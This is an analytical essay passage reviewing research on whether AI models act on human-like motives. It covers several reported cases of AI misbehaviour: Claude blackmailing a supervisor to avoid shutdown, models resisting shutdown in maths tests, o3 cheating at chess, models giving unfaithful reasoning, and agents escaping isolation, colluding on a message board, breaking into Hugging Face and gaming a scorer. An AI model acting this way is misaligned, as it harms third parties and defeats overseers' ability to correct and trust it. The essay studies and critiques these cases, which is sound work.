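These are possibilities rather than observations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an article on Anthropic's research blog, gives a fuller account and some evidence. It compares a language model to an author. To predict how a story continues, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and believes. By the end of *pre-training*, the stage in which it learns to predict text, it can therefore simulate a huge number of people and machines, real and fictional. In *post-training*, developers reward helpful and honest replies, which selects and refines the character that users mostly interact with, the Assistant.

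The best evidence comes from training that has surprising side effects. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code doesn't logically imply wanting either, but somebody who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training may have pushed the model towards a malicious character. When researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, the training no longer had this broad effect. We would expect this if the explanation is right, because writing insecure code on request isn't malicious.

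Another team found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that grew stronger when the model had gone wrong in this way. Strengthening the pattern increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The pattern also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. A trait that spreads from programming to unrelated conversations, and changes behaviour when researchers strengthen it, functions at least partly as a human-like motive. This is much stronger evidence of such a motive than a chatbot writing "I resent this".

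Marks and colleagues supply an argument for the story of AIs avenging their unpaid work, which *If Anyone Builds It* dismisses as an unargued assumption. If a model represents the Assistant as a humanlike being forced to do menial work, it may also represent the Assistant as resentful, and the Assistant might then sabotage its developer. This could happen whether or not anything in the system feels resentment. More generally, they expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. This is still a prediction, but it isn't anthropomorphism, because they explain how a model would acquire these traits.

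The Assistant may not be the only part of the system with goals. On one extreme view, the model is like an alien that has its own purposes and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, it is like an operating system with no purposes, and every goal belongs to the character running on it. Marks and colleagues don't choose between these views. They point out that programs have learned superhuman chess by trial and error without seeing human games, so a system can become goal-directed without a human character to imitate. They think much more post-training could give language models goals that don't come from such a character. Arguments like Omohundro's would then apply again, and knowing the Assistant's character would no longer be enough to predict the system's behavior. But Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased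 post-training.

### Do stories about bad AI make models behave worse?

If models learn how to behave from characters, stories about AI behaving badly could make models more likely to do so. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models on text that differed only in its coverage of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The third was trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behave badly. For the fourth, a similar quantity of invented documents showed AIs facing the same choices and behaving well.

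The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, inspired by *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The bad option would always help with many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

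| What the model read | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, including on the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance, and the bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI helped more, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as villains such as HAL 9000, so we can't tell whether the villains had caused the harm.

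Some of the differences remained after post-training. When researchers also prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

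They acknowledge that choosing between two sentences is very different from acting on one, and that their models are too weak to carry out complicated schemes. The experiment also shows that it is hard to infer motives from behaviour. A system might choose to avoid shutdown because it has worked out that shutdown would stop it from achieving something, in which case avoiding shutdown is an instrumental goal. But it might also make that choice because AIs do so in the text it has read, and then it might only be continuing a familiar pattern.

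### Blackmail at five o'clock

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known experiment on this subject, in which researchers placed Anthropic's Claude 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. Claude could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Amodei says that Claude did this in some runs but not all, and that models from the other major developers often did the same.

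Of the four explanations for clearing a town, interference fits this case, because Claude acted against the person who was about to switch it off. That doesn't explain why Claude acted to stay on. It might have valued its own survival, as people do, or wanted to finish its work for the company.

Experimenters can change the story to test whether a model blackmails its supervisor to protect its work or to keep itself running. If the company plans to replace the model with a successor that will do exactly the same work, a model that cares only about the work has no reason for blackmail, so if it blackmails the supervisor anyway, it must have another reason. If the company will instead keep the model running but has adopted aims that conflict with the model's task, a model that cares about the task has a reason for blackmail, while one that cares only about continuing to run does not. Neither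 change rules out a third possibility, that the model is writing what it expects an AI in a thriller to do.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, attributes much of the result to the story itself. It points out that, according to the study's supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In a story where an employee discovers an affair hours before a deadline and has no other way out, blackmail is the obvious next event. The experiment therefore demonstrates that models can produce blackmail, but provides little evidence of how often they would do it in an ordinary office.

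Amodei replies that developers may set similar traps by accident. Training puts a model in a vast number of situations, and in some of them bad behaviour might seem equally logical without anyone noticing until later. In his example, which used Anthropic's real training environments, researchers told Claude not to cheat on its tasks but left it opportunities to do so. After it cheated, he says, Claude decided that it must be a "bad person" and became destructive in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the environments. As with the insecure code, Claude could then cheat without this being evidence of a bad character.

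This is a good reason to take contrived experiments seriously, since training can be contrived too, but it doesn't justify using the rate of blackmail in one scenario to estimate the rate elsewhere.

### Fear of death or unfinished maths?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, ran a simpler test, which Thorstad also reviews. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down, and they counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

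How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers told them to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that this instruction had priority over all others.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test that a Google DeepMind team ran to find out why models resisted. The team mainly tested the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the test. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early.

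| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after they wipe it | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its written reasoning always included a need to finish the task or at least not to lose its progress. The last row directly tests LeCun's claim that a robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. After handing in their answers, Gemini, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini let the researchers shut them down every time. The row above it is the best evidence against a fear of death, because the threat to wipe and replace Gemini made no difference, and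 it should have made some if Gemini had been afraid.

The inequality for Russell's coffee robot also fits Gemini's behaviour. Shutdown would stop Gemini from finishing its maths problems, a clear instruction raises the penalty for disobedience, and once Gemini has submitted its answers, shutdown no longer affects the task. This explanation doesn't require Gemini to value survival for its own sake.

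Still, 1,000 runs without a failure don't prove that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures is

$$(1-q)^{1000},$$

which drops below 5 per cent only when $q$ is above about 0.3 per cent. If companies ran such a model a million times a day in similar situations, it could resist nearly 3,000 times a day without making the experiment's result surprising. The DeepMind team also didn't report a test of Grok 4, the model that had resisted most stubbornly, and they accept that resistance could return in a modified version of the task.

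In the comments below their article, one reader argues that the researchers' explanation of the behaviour doesn't make it less worrying. The reason to worry about shutdown, he writes, was always that an AI might work out that staying on helps with its goals, and "I must finish the maths" is exactly that kind of reasoning. He expects instructions to stop working as a remedy, because nobody can list every harmful action that might turn out to be useful. Another commenter replies that a model can reason this way about its current task without having learned a general tendency to protect itself, and that the experiment gives no evidence of one.

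Both are partly right. The result supports the interference explanation, because the models treated shutdown as an obstacle. But it favours a modest version of that explanation, in which the obstacle matters only until the task is finished or someone states clearly which instruction comes first. Thorstad describes his dog picking up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but he isn't disobedient, because he drops it when asked.

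Thorstad thinks these experiments offer very little support for fears of catastrophe, because a model that stayed on in Palisade's test did no significant harm. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model would resist shutdown while its actions were leading to disaster. He also says that the problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen, but that is true only when the researchers had told the models to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted nearly every time, and a problem that is worst in the most capable models should be taken seriously.

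### Talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in this research as in attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many researchers thought they were about to talk with another species. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes, but when he went through the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences", sixteen signs long, was a repeated request for an orange.

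They argue that studies of scheming AI also rely too much on anecdotes, often lack proper comparisons, don't make clear what would count as scheming, and describe the results in language that assumes the model has intentions. In one study of models that cheated at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of games, which they accept as evidence of cheating. But the chess researchers also counted unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones, as possible attempts to confuse the opponent.

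They also think the cover story can make ordinary behaviour sound sinister. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then tells it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. A model that wavers between finishing its maths and shutting down might be doing the same thing, but the story makes it sound like rebellion. DeepMind's experiment addresses this complaint well because it compared several versions of the task and tested a mundane explanation against a dramatic one.

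Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI models could learn to deceive people and gather power by copying human schemes in their training text. But they argue that such a performance is poor evidence of a motive. We can't learn what an actor wants, or how he will behave at home, from watching him convincingly play a gangster who shoots his rivals.

Marks and colleagues also describe the model as an actor, but its users deal with the character it plays. If a company gives that character access to its email, any blackmail it sends will reach a real person, whether or not anyone behind the character means it. The actor comparison weakens the claim that the model has a stable motive, but it has little bearing on how much damage the model could do.

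### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

Many of these studies rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint often changed the answer, but the models mentioned it in their written reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. A model can therefore write a plausible argument for an answer it chose for another reason, much as people do.

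A model's confession can be equally misleading. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and Claude continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. They suggest that the model knew the Assistant was an AI and gave it the kind of secret goal that AIs have in stories.

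Models also write about the possibility that they are being tested. In 33 per cent of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply with the shutdown message, it considered whether the message was part of the real puzzle. In the version with an advance warning, it did so in 89 per cent. A model that treats its shutdown as part of a puzzle may not be trying to protect itself. But suspecting a test can also make a model look better than it is. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered a model internally so that it behaved as though it wasn't being tested, it became more misaligned.

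A model's stated reasons are still useful as clues. Gemini's remarks about unfinished maths suggested an explanation, which the DeepMind team tested by removing the conflict between the maths and the shutdown. The resulting change in behaviour is much better evidence than the remarks.

### The Hugging Face incident

Experiments leave open what models do in situations nobody has scripted. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an unreleased research model, and states that the models had reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

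*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that AI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to find out how the agents had behaved.

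Greenblatt, in a summary published under the same title, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to understand how the scorer worked.

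The agents don't seem to have acted out of contempt. Hugging Face had no quarrel with them, and METR's explanation doesn't depend on what they thought of its staff. The cost explanation, taken loosely, fits the break-in fairly well, because Hugging Face's systems seemed to contain something useful and the agents gave too little weight to the company's wishes. The interference explanation fits their escape from isolation, because OpenAI's controls were blocking them from what they were after. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect of the agents' attempt to pass a test. The incident is evidence about how AI systems treat obstacles and other people's property, but not about extinction, since nobody died and the agents weren't trying to remove anyone.

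The agents didn't all behave alike. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes one that decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious. About 500 others on the message board didn't join the attack, although that doesn't mean they objected to it. This variety is a problem for arguments that treat every AI as pursuing a single goal. But one agent's refusal didn't stop the 700 that took part, so a developer can't rely on the indifference of most agents and the scruples of a few to prevent an attack.

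The motive is also a reconstruction, and noze adds that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. A full explanation would have to cover training as well as the agents' stated aims. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's account that the behaviour emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs rewarded such behaviour. If they did, the agents may have learned to care about scores, much as the agent in *AI 2027* learned to gather resources, and a high score might have become a final goal.

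### Has any model harmed people for being inefficient?

None of these studies found a model that harmed people because it judged them inefficient. The fictional supervisor in the blackmail experiment was about to switch Claude off, and the maths tests involved no harm to anyone. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were trying to get something the company had.

None of the experiments was designed to look for contempt, though, so their failure to find it is only weak evidence that models lack it. A better test could adapt the data centre example. Researchers could offer a model three equally good sites: an empty plain, a town of productive people and a town of people who produce very little. An indifferent model would choose whichever site was easiest to build on, normally the plain. A model that went out of its way to clear the unproductive town for no gain would be showing something like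 contempt. The researchers would also have to vary the wording, in case the model was only following a hint about what sort of story it was in.

The work on characters gives some reason to run such a test. Human writing contains plenty of contempt for people seen as burdens, and Grok's "emotional parasites" reply shows that a chatbot can reproduce it on request. The insecure-code experiments suggest that training can turn a way of talking into a broader trait. Whether this could happen with contempt for the inefficient is an open question. If it did, developers might be able to train it away, as Tice and colleagues' results with good examples suggest.

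The implications for far more capable systems are less clear. The models in the shutdown tests date from 2025, and developers have already replaced them with better ones. But present systems do show that training can give a model traits nobody intended, that a model can resist shutdown without any apparent fear of death, and that hundreds of agents can cooperate on something their developer never asked for. These findings are evidence against the claim that because AI didn't evolve, it cannot behave dangerously.

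These experiments don't show how often a superintelligence would do such things. More training might wear away the human-like character, including its spite and its scruples, or make it more stable. A more capable model would also have more to gain from doing such things. Gemini gave up only a few maths answers when it obeyed a clear instruction to shut down, so its obedience is a poor guide to what a system would do if obeying meant giving up control of the world's factories.
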